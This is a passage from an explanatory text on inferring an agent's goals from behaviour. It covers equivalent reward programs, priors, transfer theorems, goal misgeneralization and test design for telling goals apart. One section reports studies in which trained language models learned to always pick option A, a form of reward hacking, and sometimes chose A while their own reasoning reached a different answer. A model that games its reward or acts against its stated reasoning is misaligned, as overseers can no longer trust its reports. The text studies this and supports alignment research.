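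These successes don't show which policy people follow, because none of the three studies compares the two. *A logical framework to study concept-learning biases* points out that most studies use concepts with a single minimal rule, for which the policies can't differ much.

A direct test would use concepts whose shortest rules are equally long but have different numbers of equivalents. For example, "p and q and r and s" can be written as 120 equivalent texts of the same length. "p and (q or (r and s))" has the same number of symbols, but only eight such texts, which come from swapping the two sides of each operator. The two concepts start with equal probability under the shortest-text policy, but if the probabilities of all equivalent texts are added, the conjunction starts 15 times as probable and should be easier to learn. People may find pure conjunctions easy for other reasons, so the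 experiment would need many such pairs.

### Odds that the data cannot change

The choice of policy matters little when data can distinguish the goals. If each episode is twice as likely under one goal as under the other, seven episodes shift the odds by a factor of 128, which is enough to outweigh a factor of 120 in the prior odds.

It matters much more when the goals predict the same data. By Bayes' rule,

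P(A | data) / P(F | data) = P(A) / P(F) × P(data | A) / P(data | F).

As long as the coin lies in cell 4, A and F give every episode the same probability, so the last fraction is always 1. If A starts with twice the weight of F, it still has twice the weight after 10,000 episodes. Their combined probability may rise from 1% to 99% as the record rules out other goals, but A will always have two-thirds of it.

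Now suppose someone moves the coin. The observer gives A and F odds of 2 to 1, which come entirely from the prior. If the grammar had a synonym for `cell 4` and the observer summed over texts, the odds would be about even. The designer's choice of vocabulary would then change the prediction, and no number of episodes in the old corridor could correct it. The three-node reward machine that fitted the block task has a similar lasting advantage over the true four-node machine if the prior favours fewer nodes.

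Chan and Cotterell prove a similar result for their method. If the method stops, it returns the wrong class exactly when a class with more prior weight than the true one fits every answer it has received.

### Simplicity and the agent's planner

So far the observer has assumed a rule, such as noisy rationality, that turns a goal into behaviour. If the observer has to infer this rule too, many more explanations fit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the rule a planner and look for pairs of a planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy. Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because some planner ignores the reward function it is given and always outputs that policy.

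In the corridor, all these pairs make the agent walk straight to the coin:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Goes right whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move right |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move right |
| Gets the highest return it can | 1 for reaching the coin |
| Gets the lowest return it can | −1 for reaching the coin |

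Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the top three degenerate. Watching the agent in more buildings doesn't rule them out, because the observer can construct such pairs from the agent's policy across all the buildings. The data don't change the prior odds among them.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest pair of planner and reward does not identify the true pair. Running a pair's planner on its reward produces the policy, so the shortest program for the policy is at most slightly longer than the simplest pair. A degenerate pair needs only the policy and a few extra instructions, so it is also within a few bits of the simplest. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds only a few bits too, so the true pair has a counterpart of similar length with the opposite goal.

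They then argue, but do not prove, that the true pair for a human is probably much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to separate preferences from biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. The true pair must specify how large this effect is and that it is a mistake, not a preference, while the degenerate pairs only have to reproduce what people do.

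The conjecture is also the weakest point, because the true pair may be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. If an agent finds coins in a million buildings, a list of its actions would be much longer than "plan a route to the coin". Each degenerate pair would then have to contain the true planner and goal plus some extra code. If the extra code takes 10 bits, a prior of 2⁻ⁿ for a pair n bits long favours the true pair over the degenerate one by 1,024 to 1.

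That lead may be small, because it depends on the language. Reversing both signs might take only two extra bits, which gives the true pair odds of 4 to 1 that no data can improve. The weights of the alternatives also add up, so a thousand unintended pairs, each 10 bits longer than the true one, would together have almost as much weight as it does.

Another objection is that the same argument would apply to physics, where few people conclude that simplicity is useless. Physicists explain events with laws and starting conditions, and a degenerate theory could put the whole history of the universe into the "laws". But someone who only wants to predict events can use either theory, while an observer who wants to help an agent get what it wants needs to separate the reward from the planner.

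Penalising slow programs doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a planner that ignores its reward runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also fails, because each degenerate pair has one trivially simple part.

The most practical reply is to add assumptions about the planner. If the observer assumes noisy rationality, an agent with no reward should wander at random and an agent with a reward of −1 for the coin should avoid it, so a record of straight walks is evidence against both rewards. But people's mistakes are often systematic, and an observer who treats them as random noise can infer the wrong goal. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 2015 work in which Evans and colleagues inferred specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with preferences. They also cite a method for learning the planner from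 data, starting from noisy rationality.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept this reply. They call such additions normative assumptions and claim only that they can't be derived from behaviour and simplicity. People routinely agree about what others want, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

Evidence from inside the agent can also help distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour. In one example, Alice calls a bet in poker, either because she wants to win money or because she wants her opponent Bob to win. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is high. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is low. Both programs call in this hand, but their code suggests opposite goals. This inference works only if the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that chance. A trained neural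 network has no such labels, so an observer would first have to work out what its internal quantities represent.

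## When equivalent goals begin to produce different behaviour

As long as the coin lies in cell 4, programs A and F predict the same behaviour, so an observer can merge them without making mistakes. A change to the setup, such as a different layout, discount, floor or agent, breaks some of the corridor's equivalences and leaves others intact.

### Four changes to the corridor

Suppose the coin is now in cell 1, the agent starts in cell 2, and the episode ends at either end of the corridor. With goal A the agent goes left to the coin, and with goal F it goes right to cell 4. Program E gives −1 for every step, so an agent with that goal heads for the nearer end. From cell 2 that is cell 1, where the coin is, so E still produces the same behaviour as A. Their behaviour differs only if the agent starts in cell 3. E's agent then goes right, for a return of −1 instead of the −1.9 it would get by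 going left, while A's agent still goes left.

D's agent also goes left, partly because D's potential in cell 1 happens to be 0. Shaping is harmless only if the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends. In the old corridor, the potential in cell 1 could have been any number, because no episode ended there. A potential of −2 would now keep the agent away from the coin.

Suppose the coin is back in cell 4 and the agent's discount is 0.5, while D still has 0.9 written into it. Under D, taking the coin from cell 3 gives −1. Stepping back to cell 2 gives −1.1 and returning to cell 3 gives 0.8, so moving between the two cells forever returns (−1.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.25) = −0.933. That is slightly better than −1, so the agent keeps moving between cells 2 and 3 and never takes the coin, whereas under A it still walks straight to it.

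If the agent's discount is γ, D's shaping equals correct shaping plus an extra reward of (0.9 − γ) × Φ(next cell). At a discount of 0.5, the agent gets an extra 0.4 each time it enters cell 2 and an extra 0.8 each time it enters cell 3. D's potentials are small, so the extra reward changes the best behaviour only for discounts between about 0.16 and 0.64. Potentials 100 times as large would still be harmless at 0.9, but at 0.89 they would keep the agent away from the coin. A grammar can avoid the problem if its shaping terms use the agent's discount instead of a fixed number, but the observer then has to know the discount.

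In the slippery corridor, where a move right from cell 3 fails a fifth of the time, "4 for slipping" was equivalent to "1 for the coin". If the floor is dried, the slipping program never gives a reward, so its agent gains nothing by moving. If a dry route of the same length is added beside the slippery one, an agent rewarded for the coin should take the dry route, and an agent rewarded for slipping should take the slippery one.

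The last change is to make the agent noisily rational instead of optimal. An optimal agent never bumps the wall, so G's penalty of 5 doesn't affect its behaviour. A noisily rational agent with a β of 1 should bump the wall on about 48% of its choices in cell 1 under A, but on only 0.6% under G.

The table compares each program's predictions with A's after each change. The slipping program starts from the slippery corridor.

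| Program | Coin in cell 1 | Discount 0.5 | Slipping abolished | Noisy agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, double negation | Same: rewards match on every history | Same: rewards match | Same: rewards match | Same: rewards match |
| C, 2 for the coin | Same: every return doubles | Same: every return doubles | Same: every return doubles | Fewer mistakes: gaps between actions double |
| D, shaping | Same: potential is 0 at both ends | Different: text still contains 0.9 | Same: potentials still cancel | Same: gaps between actions match |
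| 4 for slipping | Different: only cell 3 offers a reward | Same: each try still averages 0.8 | Different: no reward is left | Same: each try still averages 0.8 |
| E, −1 per step | Different from cell 3: either end will do | Same: only the coin ends the episode | Same: only the coin ends the episode | Fewer mistakes: gaps are nine times as large |
| F, 1 for cell 4 | Different: the coin has left cell 4 | Same: the coin is in cell 4 | Same: the coin is in cell 4 | Same: rewards match |
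| G, fine for bumping | Same: the episode ends before any bump | Same: an optimal agent never bumps | Same: an optimal agent never bumps | Different: the fine makes bumps rarer |

Only B survives every change, though the "fewer mistakes" entries help only an observer who knows β.

### How far predictions can diverge

The slipping program belongs to a family of programs that give a reward of L for reaching the coin and 4 − 4L for slipping, where L is any number. Goal A has L = 1, and the slipping program has L = 0. In the slippery corridor, each try has an expected reward of 0.8 × L + 0.2 × (4 − 4L) = 0.8 for every L, so we can't infer L from the agent's behaviour there. On a dry floor, the same move gives a reward of L, so the agent should avoid the coin if L is −1.

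Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. S'-redistribution under the old transition probabilities can turn any reward function into one whose expected rewards under any new probabilities equal whatever numbers we choose, one for each action in each state where the probabilities differ. For each such action, the average reward over its outcomes must stay the same under the old probabilities and equal the chosen number under the new ones. These two equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

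The result applies to anything an observer could calculate from Q-values, including optimal and noisily rational policies. No amount of such data limits what the inferred goal rewards in the places that changed.

The theorem requires rewards that can depend on the next state. If a grammar's programs can't read the next state, the family above shrinks to one program, "0.8 for trying". But Skalse and colleagues point out that an observer who restricts the grammar this way is assuming that the true goal ignores outcomes. "Reach the coin" depends on outcomes, so on a dry floor each try is worth 1 under that goal, while "0.8 for trying" still gives 0.8.

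Skalse and Abate later showed that if the transition probabilities change in even one state, the old data no longer determine which policies are optimal. Every class of reward functions that the old data can't distinguish then contains pairs whose STARC distance in the new environment reaches or approaches 1, the distance between goals that rank policies in opposite orders. Changing the discount has the same effect, unless the agent's actions never affect which state comes next.

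One example is a grid on which the agent slips diagonally. If it tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Two reward functions both average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for left, and 0 for up or down. Without slipping, one rewards going right and the other rewards going left. The second could, for example, give −1 for a step straight right and 2 for either diagonal step to the right, which averages 1 when the agent slips.

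An observer can also get the environment wrong while inferring the goal. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed transition probabilities are off by any amount, the STARC error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, a value they describe as very large. If the discount is even slightly wrong, the inferred rewards are not guaranteed to give even the right optimal policies. A wrong β matters much less, because it only rescales the inferred rewards and leaves the ranking of policies correct.

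These are worst cases, and when the environment changes only slightly, it takes an extreme reward function to produce them. Suppose the chance of slipping falls only from 20% to 19%. A program that keeps the average reward per try at 0.8 on the old floor, but lowers it to −1 on the new one so that the agent avoids the coin, has to give −35.2 for the coin and 144.8 for slipping. Most observers would find this an unlikely goal, and a prior that penalises long or extreme programs would give it little weight. Skalse and Abate outline how to confine their analysis to simple reward functions in this way. Protection against the worst cases then relies on the assumption that the true goal is simple, rather than on the data.

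### Trained agents with more than one candidate goal

The CoinRun agents that ran past the moved coin had trained on levels where "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also varied how often the coin appeared in a random place during training. Placing it randomly in just 2% of the levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour on the test levels, and raising that percentage improved it further. The paper also found that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere.

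Counting coins is a poor way to tell the two goals apart, because an agent running to the end often hits the coin by accident. In a rerun described in *CoinRun*, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small gap may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

A low score can also mean that the agent has lost its skills in the new levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this by measuring how well agents do at the suspected substitute goal, which the researchers never used for training. In one game, the agent needs keys to open chests but earns reward only for opening the chests. The test levels have at most three chests within reach, so an agent that carries more than three keys is probably collecting keys for their own sake. The agents' scores on the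 substitute goal suggested that they were still competent but pursuing a different goal.

The goal an agent adopts depends on more than the rewards. In a maze experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that agents in their own mazes generalised more by shape than by colour, so an observer can't assume that either feature will always matter more.

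Brown and Young analysed 108 agents, each trained to reach one object, or one object and then another. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. Values from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have. If the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably. Two agents may therefore finish training on the same task, do equally well at it, and still behave differently elsewhere because of what they learned earlier.

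### The same ambiguity in language models

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a close analogue of CoinRun for language models. They trained small open models on 1,266 multiple-choice maths questions and always put the correct answer at option A. Only correct answers were rewarded, but "choose the correct answer" and "choose A" earned the same rewards. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

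After the biased training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% of the questions right, roughly what guessing would achieve. When the researchers had shuffled the options during training as well, the same model got about 67% right and chose A 33% of the time. Larger Qwen2.5 models remained highly accurate even after the biased training. The same questions and rewards led to different behaviour in different models, so an observer can't work out the goal from the training record alone.

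The bias toward A also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose A 77% of the time after biased training, against 27% after unbiased training. Mishra and colleagues then trained the biased models for another 200 steps with shuffled options. Some returned to normal, but two of the three 1.5-billion-parameter runs still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions. Fifty questions are too few for precise rates, but the 50-point difference between biased and unbiased training is unlikely to be due to chance.

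In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built the ambiguity into a small model by teaching it to answer questions as either Alice or Bob. Alice answers questions labelled "A" correctly and refuses those labelled "B", and Bob does the opposite. At first the model used each name about half the time. They then trained it with rewards only for correct answers to A-labelled questions. Its accuracy on these rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while its accuracy on the same questions labelled "B" fell from 0.40 to 0, because it now nearly always answered as Alice.

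Barzdukas and colleagues accept that their model is artificial, so their experiment shows that such a failure is possible, not that it is common. They also analyse a simple mathematical model in which training only changes the weights of fixed policies. If two policies tie for the highest training reward but one starts with more weight, its lead over the other keeps growing while any worse policy remains in the mixture. Training can therefore strengthen one of two tied goals even though the rewards don't favour it. By contrast, when an observer updates by Bayes' rule, the odds between two tied goals never change.

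### Behaviour and internal goals

All these experiments measure behaviour. Saying "this agent's goal is to reach the right-hand end" may mean only that a goal program that gives 1 for reaching the end predicts the agent's behaviour well. It may also mean that something inside the agent represents the end of the level and selects actions that lead there, which is a much stronger claim. These experiments offer little direct evidence for the stronger claim.

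The formal definition in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* is based on behaviour, specifically whether an agent's path is more probable if the agent pursues some goal than if it follows an arbitrary policy. In a small grid, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, but only about 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed. The researchers state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a trained network learns to run its own optimisation process.

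The researchers partly examined the internals of the CoinRun agents. Each agent has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic assigned high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and the highest values when the agent was just in front of the end wall. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's apparent goal, the agent should have stopped at the wall, but it went straight through in all 114 cases. "Move right" predicts the actor's choices and "be at the wall" fits the critic's estimates, so neither program describes the whole agent.

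Some of the language models in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues showed a similar split, in which their written reasoning often reached the correct number but they chose A anyway. In the biased 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a numerical comparison detected this in 19% of answers, while another language model acting as judge detected it in 66%. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but both figures are far above the 0% and 6% measured for the same model after unbiased training. "Choose A" predicts the model's choices well but doesn't show that the model can often still solve the problem. Training rewarded only the format and the chosen option, so the reasoning and the choice did not have to agree.

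Brown and Young provide the best evidence that a single list of values can summarise an agent's behaviour. They fitted a score for each object using some of the pairs, then predicted which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. They were right 89.73% of the time, even though training didn't require the agent to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects. But they define preferences by how often the agent reaches each object, so the scores needn't correspond to anything it stores.

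Two goal programs can predict the same actions but describe different mechanisms. This difference may not matter to an observer who only wants to predict behaviour. It matters if the observer plans to search a network for the goal, or to change the network and predict what happens next. The two programs may then have to stay separate.

### A rule for merging

In the last section, A had twice the weight of F. Suppose an observer merges them, keeps A as the representative, and gives it all the weight. When the coin moves to cell 1, the observer predicts with certainty that an agent starting in cell 2 will go left. An observer who kept the programs apart would predict left with probability 2/3 and right with probability 1/3. If the agent goes right, the observer who merged them has assigned probability 0 to what happened.

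Merging programs leaves a prediction unchanged, whatever their weights, only if the programs give the same prediction. An observer should therefore merge two programs only if they give the same predictions about everything the result will be used to predict. This extends the earlier test of whether data are sufficient for a purpose, since the purpose now includes every environment, discount and noise level for which the observer wants a prediction.

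If the observer only needs the optimal behaviour in the old corridor, all seven programs, A to G, can merge. If the observer also wants predictions for the moved coin from cells 2 and 3, E and F must each be kept separate, which leaves A, B, C, D and G together. Adding a discount of 0.5 removes D from that group, and adding a noisy agent with a known β removes C and G, so only A and B can still merge.

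"Everything" also includes future evidence. To an observer who allows for noise, straight walks are evidence for G over A, but an observer who has already merged the two can't use them to tell the goals apart.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* takes a related distinction from earlier work by Amin and Singh. Some goals are hard to tell apart because they differ only in representation, as when one doubles the other's rewards. Others are hard to tell apart because the agent never encounters a situation where they would lead to different behaviour. A pair can move from one group to the other. In the corridor, A and D differ only in representation as long as the discount is 0.9, but not if the observer also wants to predict the behaviour of an agent with a discount of 0.5.

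### Merging for the search and splitting for predictions

Following the rule strictly can be impractical, because every new kind of event doubles the number of distinct true-or-false goals. Moving the coin raised the number from 8 to 32. With 20 kinds of move there would be more than a million goals, and with numerical rewards there is no limit. The observer also rarely knows in advance which environments will matter.

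Keeping every distinction can make the predictions useless too. The transfer theorem implies that, for almost any behaviour on a changed floor, some reward function fits the old data and predicts that behaviour. A list of all these functions would rule out almost nothing, so the observer would have to rely on the prior to make a prediction.

A sensible compromise is to merge programs while searching and split them again before making predictions. Suppose a search produces 5,000 programs that fall into 40 classes, and the programs in each class predict the same behaviour in the old corridor. The observer can score them all against the record by working out the behaviour of just one program from each class. But the observer should store each class's members with their prior weights, or store the class as a tree automaton if it is too large to list.

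When the coin moves, the observer calculates each member's rewards in the new layout and groups the members that now give identical rewards. A planner then computes the behaviour for each group, and the observer adds up the weights of the groups that lead to the same action. If nearly all the weight is on one action, the observer can predict it without knowing which goal is correct. If the weight is divided, as it is between A and F, the observer should report both predictions and say that the prior determined the odds.

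This works only if the search kept the programs. The search in the old corridor discarded `cell 4` as a duplicate of `coin`, so there would be nothing to split. To prevent this, the observer can add invented moves, such as reaching a coin in cell 2 or reaching cell 4 when it is empty, to the inputs the search uses to compare programs. With those two moves included, the search keeps both conditions. The observer can still put them in one class for scoring, because neither invented move occurs in the recorded behaviour.

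## Observations that tell equivalent goals apart

Two goal programs that fit the record equally well may predict different actions in another situation. The observer can look for such a situation, put the agent in it, and discard the program whose prediction fails. A single episode with the coin in another cell can change the odds between A and F, which more episodes in the old corridor would never do.

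### Distinguishing inputs

The same idea has a longer history in program synthesis. Jha, Gulwani and colleagues used it in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (2010) to work out what deliberately obscured programs, including malware, do. They could run the obscured program on any input, much as an observer can run a trained agent, and wanted a readable program that did the same thing.

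Their method uses a constraint solver to find a program that fits all the examples so far, then a second program that also fits and an input on which the two give different outputs. Course slides from Purdue University call such inputs "distinguishing inputs". Running the obscured program on the input rules out at least one of the two candidates. The cycle repeats until the solver proves that no such input exists, which means that all the remaining candidates are equivalent.

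Lecture slides by Seshia, who worked on the method, include the task of turning off the rightmost run of 1s in a binary number, so that 10110 becomes 10000. The rule "keep only the leftmost 1" fits that example too. The two rules differ on the input 11010, where the first gives 11000 and the second gives 10000.

Any distinguishing input rules out at least one candidate, but some rule out far more than others. In *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (2020), Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues looked for the most pertinent question to ask a user. In *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis* (PLDI 2020), Ruyi Ji and colleagues define the best question as the one that leaves the least probability on the remaining programs in the worst case. Finding it among a huge number of programs is slow, so one of their algorithms estimates it from a sample. If every question halves the candidates,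 ten questions are enough to reduce 1,000 programs to one.

### Choosing a test in the corridor

Suppose an optimal agent has walked straight to the coin, and the observer gives programs A, E, F and G equal probability. The first two tests below put the coin in cell 1 and end the episode when the agent reaches either end of the corridor. The third puts the coin back in cell 4, behind a door that opens only if the agent bumps the wall in cell 1. The fourth replaces that wall with a trapdoor that ends the episode.

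| Test | A: coin | E: −1 per step | F: cell 4 | G: coin, fine for bumping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in cell 1, start in cell 2 | Left | Left | Right | Left |
| Coin in cell 1, start in cell 3 | Left | Right | Right | Left |
| Locked door, start in cell 1 | Bumps | Bumps | Bumps | Never bumps |
| Trapdoor, start in cell 1 | Right | Left | Right | Right |

Starting the agent in cell 3 is the best first test, because either result rules out two programs. If the agent goes left, A and G remain, and testing with the locked door tells them apart. If it goes right, E and F remain, and starting the agent in cell 2 tells them apart.

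A test with more than two outcomes can do better. Give the agent a room with four exits:

- The first ends the episode in one move.
- The second leads to an empty cell 4 in two moves.
- The third leads to the coin in two moves, but the agent has to bump a wall to open it.
- The fourth leads to the coin in three moves without a bump.

An agent with goal E takes the first exit, and one with goal F takes the second. Under goal A, the third exit is best, with a return of 0.9 against 0.81 for the fourth. Under goal G, the fine makes the fourth exit best. One episode is therefore enough to tell which of the four goals the agent has, provided the observer has thought of all four.

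"Evenly" here means by probability, not by number of programs. If A had half the probability and the other three goals a sixth each, starting the agent in cell 3 would split the probability two-thirds to one-third. The observer could instead hide the coin behind the left wall, where the agent has to bump to reach it, and still end the episode at cell 4. This would split the probability in half, because only an agent with goal A would bump.

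No test can separate A from B, because their rewards match on every history. Watching an optimal agent can't separate A from C, because doubling every return never changes the best policies. An observer could slowly tell A and C apart by watching a noisy agent with a known β, which would bump the wall less often under C.

Noise also means that a failed prediction lowers a program's probability instead of eliminating the program. In the test with the coin in cell 1, a start in cell 3 and β at 10, a first step to the left is only about 8 times as likely under A as under F, because an agent heading for cell 4 loses little by stepping back once. The observer should let the episode finish, because if the agent then takes the coin, the full path is about 54,000 times as likely under A as under F.

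### How many environments it takes

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) ask how many environments an observer must test an agent in to recover its entire reward function. They assume that the agent is optimal, that its reward depends only on its state, and that the observer sees its whole policy in each environment. If the observer can choose any transitions, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

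The method has two stages. In the first stage, the observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other member of the pair. Its choice shows which state it values more. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each round halves the candidates for the best state. The observer then finds the worst state with a second series of rounds.

In the second stage, the agent chooses between staying in a state and taking a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If it takes the gamble, the observer raises α; if it stays, the observer lowers α. The value of α at which the agent is indifferent gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to best. Again, one environment can test all the states at once. With 16 states, it takes four rounds to find the best state, four to find the worst, and seven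 more to locate every other reward to within 1% of the range.

The scale and an added constant remain unknown. The constant is harmless in Amin and Singh's setting, where the agent collects it for ever, but it would matter in the corridor if the extra reward stopped at the coin. Adding 1 to every move under A would raise the return for the straight walk to 3.52, but walking back and forth for ever would then return 10.

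Few observers can rearrange the world so freely, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only build walls in a grid. In their example, an agent always takes a shortest path to square x, and passes through square y if one of those paths does. The agent may get a small reward at y, or it may get none and just be breaking ties. The observer can add walls that make x far away but leave y close. If the agent then goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, y must be rewarding, and the observer can use the distances to estimate how the two rewards compare.

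Their greedy algorithm picks the maze that would rule out the most reward functions if the agent gave the least informative response possible. They tested it on 10-by-10 grids with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's reward averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. No method that used a single maze got the error below 5. The greedy algorithm considered only ten randomly generated mazes at each step, so even a rough search improved on random choice.

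Some differences between reward functions are not worth testing. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) chooses environments by maximin Bayesian regret. It looks for an environment where even the learner's best policy would be expected to lose a lot of return because the learner is unsure of the reward. Under this rule, the learner has no reason to test for the difference between A and C. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks, aiming to generalise to new ones.

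### Two agents with the same goal

If the agent randomises in a known way, two environments can be enough, and the observer need not choose them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study maximum-entropy agents. With λ as the known weight on randomness, they prove that the reward functions consistent with one agent's policy π are exactly

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × mean of v(next state),

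where v can be any function of the state. The policy leaves one number per state undetermined, because the agent's choices mix the immediate reward with the value of where it ends up.

A second agent with the same rewards but a different discount or different transitions mixes the two in another way. Setting the two formulas for r equal gives one linear equation for each state and action:

v₁(s) − γ₁ × mean₁ of v₁ − v₂(s) + γ₂ × mean₂ of v₂ = λ log π₂(a | s) − λ log π₁(a | s),

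where the means are over next states in each agent's environment. Cao and colleagues prove that these equations determine the reward up to a constant if the pair of environments is "value-distinguishing". This means that when the right-hand side is 0 everywhere, v₁ or v₂ has to be constant. λ fixes the scale, which Amin and Singh's optimal agents leave open.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a condition that an observer can check. With n states there are 2n unknown values, and the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the coefficient matrix has rank 2n − 1. If only the discount differs, the observer can instead subtract each other action's transition matrix from that of the first action and stack the results. The stacked matrix must have rank n − 1.

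In a deterministic world, the observer can check that second condition by drawing a line between any two cells that the agent can choose between from some cell. In the corridor, the agent can choose between cells 1 and 2 from cell 1, between 1 and 3 from cell 2, and between 2 and 4 from cell 3. These lines connect all four cells, so the condition holds (treating the end of the episode as staying in cell 4). The observer could therefore tell D from A by watching one agent with a discount of 0.9 and another with 0.5.

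If the corridor were a ring of four cells, the lines would join 1 to 3 and 2 to 4, and the condition would fail. Every move would take the agent from an odd cell to an even one or back. The agent couldn't affect how often it visited even cells, so an observer couldn't tell from its behaviour whether it got a bonus there.

Even in the corridor, these equations recover a table of numbers, not a program. A and F have the same table as long as the coin lies in cell 4, so the table can separate them only if it includes the coin's position. But Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of agents can identify the reward if the state includes something that changes, or stays fixed, regardless of what the agent does. For example, an agent might get 3 extra reward on every step while the coin is in cell 1, before and after the episode ends, and its behaviour would not reveal this.

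Such a bonus doesn't affect the agent's choices, so the observer may still be able to predict them. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition for when this is possible, which holds when watching a third agent in the new environment would add no information about the reward. In a grid where wind pushed the agent, they could never recover the full reward, but after observing four agents in four wind patterns they could find the optimal policy for any other pattern. In a model of a firm's investment, the matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799, but the two observed agents still determined behaviour in a third market. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, Rolland and colleagues recovered it exactly.

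The first of three practical obstacles is that all these results assume a reward that depends on the state and action but not on the outcome. If the agent gets 4 for slipping, the expected reward for each try changes when the floor dries, so two agents on different floors would have different reward tables and the equations would be wrong. Changing only the discount avoids this problem but recovers only the expected reward for each try.

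The observer must also know the transitions accurately, because small errors can change a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues give a margin of safety for estimated transitions. Cao and colleagues warn that nearly dependent equations magnify errors in the estimated policies.

The third obstacle is finding two agents with the same goal. Retraining a network with a different discount may produce a different goal, as Brown and Young's experiments with the order of training suggest. Rolland and colleagues propose watching one agent adapt as its environment changes. This is safer as long as the agent's goal stays the same.

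### Asking about fragments

An agent's choice of action always reflects everything it expects to follow, whereas a comparison between two short fragments of behaviour excludes what happens after them. The move from cell 3 to the coin is better than the move from cell 1 to cell 2 under A, but worse under D. Asking someone which move is better therefore separates two programs that no demonstration at a discount of 0.9 could separate.

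Comparisons of fragments can also distinguish goals that reward different outcomes of the same action differently. An agent on the slippery floor can't choose whether it slips, but a person can choose between a fragment where it slips and one where it succeeds. The fragments need to be shorter than complete episodes because, as Skalse and colleagues prove, comparisons of complete episodes can't detect shaping that gives every starting state the same potential. A and D therefore remain indistinguishable when the complete episodes being compared start in cell 1.

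Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two kinds of data leaves less ambiguity than either alone if each reveals some difference that the other misses. They found that within one environment, most kinds of data fail to distinguish the same goals, so a new environment may help more than a new kind of question.

Comparisons normally come from the person whose goal the observer wants to learn. If the goal belongs to a trained agent, the comparisons have to come from the agent, and most agents can't provide them. A language model can, but its answers may not come from the same process as its actions.

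### Choosing histories for a reward machine

Testing takes more work if the goal has memory, because the observer has to choose a whole history instead of a starting cell. The 2026 method of Shehab and colleagues selects these histories for the patrol robot from the section on reward machines. This time the observer also has to infer which cells belong to which room.

As before, if the robot's action probabilities in the same cell differ after two histories, the histories must lead to different nodes. The method works as follows:

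1. Find the machines that fit all histories up to a modest length. For the patrol, 6,895 histories of up to six steps left 1,152 machines.
2. Draw a random sample of the surviving machines, such as 200.
3. For each sampled machine, search at random for pairs of histories, one step longer than before, that end in the same cell and at the same node of that machine.
4. Score each pair. Count the sampled machines that send its two histories to the same node and those that send them to different nodes, and take the smaller count. With 200 machines the best score is 100.
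5. Query the 250 pairs with the highest scores, by checking whether the robot's action probabilities differ after the two histories.
6. If they differ, add the pair as a constraint, which removes every machine that sends both histories to the same node.
7. Stop if the surviving machines differ only in their names. Otherwise add one step to the histories and return to step 2.

The score treats both answers alike, but the observer can't remove any machine if the probabilities match, because a robot may behave identically at two different nodes. An even split is still a sensible target. Suppose all machines are equally likely, a share s of them separate the two histories, and the robot always behaves differently at different nodes. The query then finds a difference with probability s, and finding one removes a share 1 − s of the machines. The expected share removed is s(1 − s), which is largest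 when s is one half.

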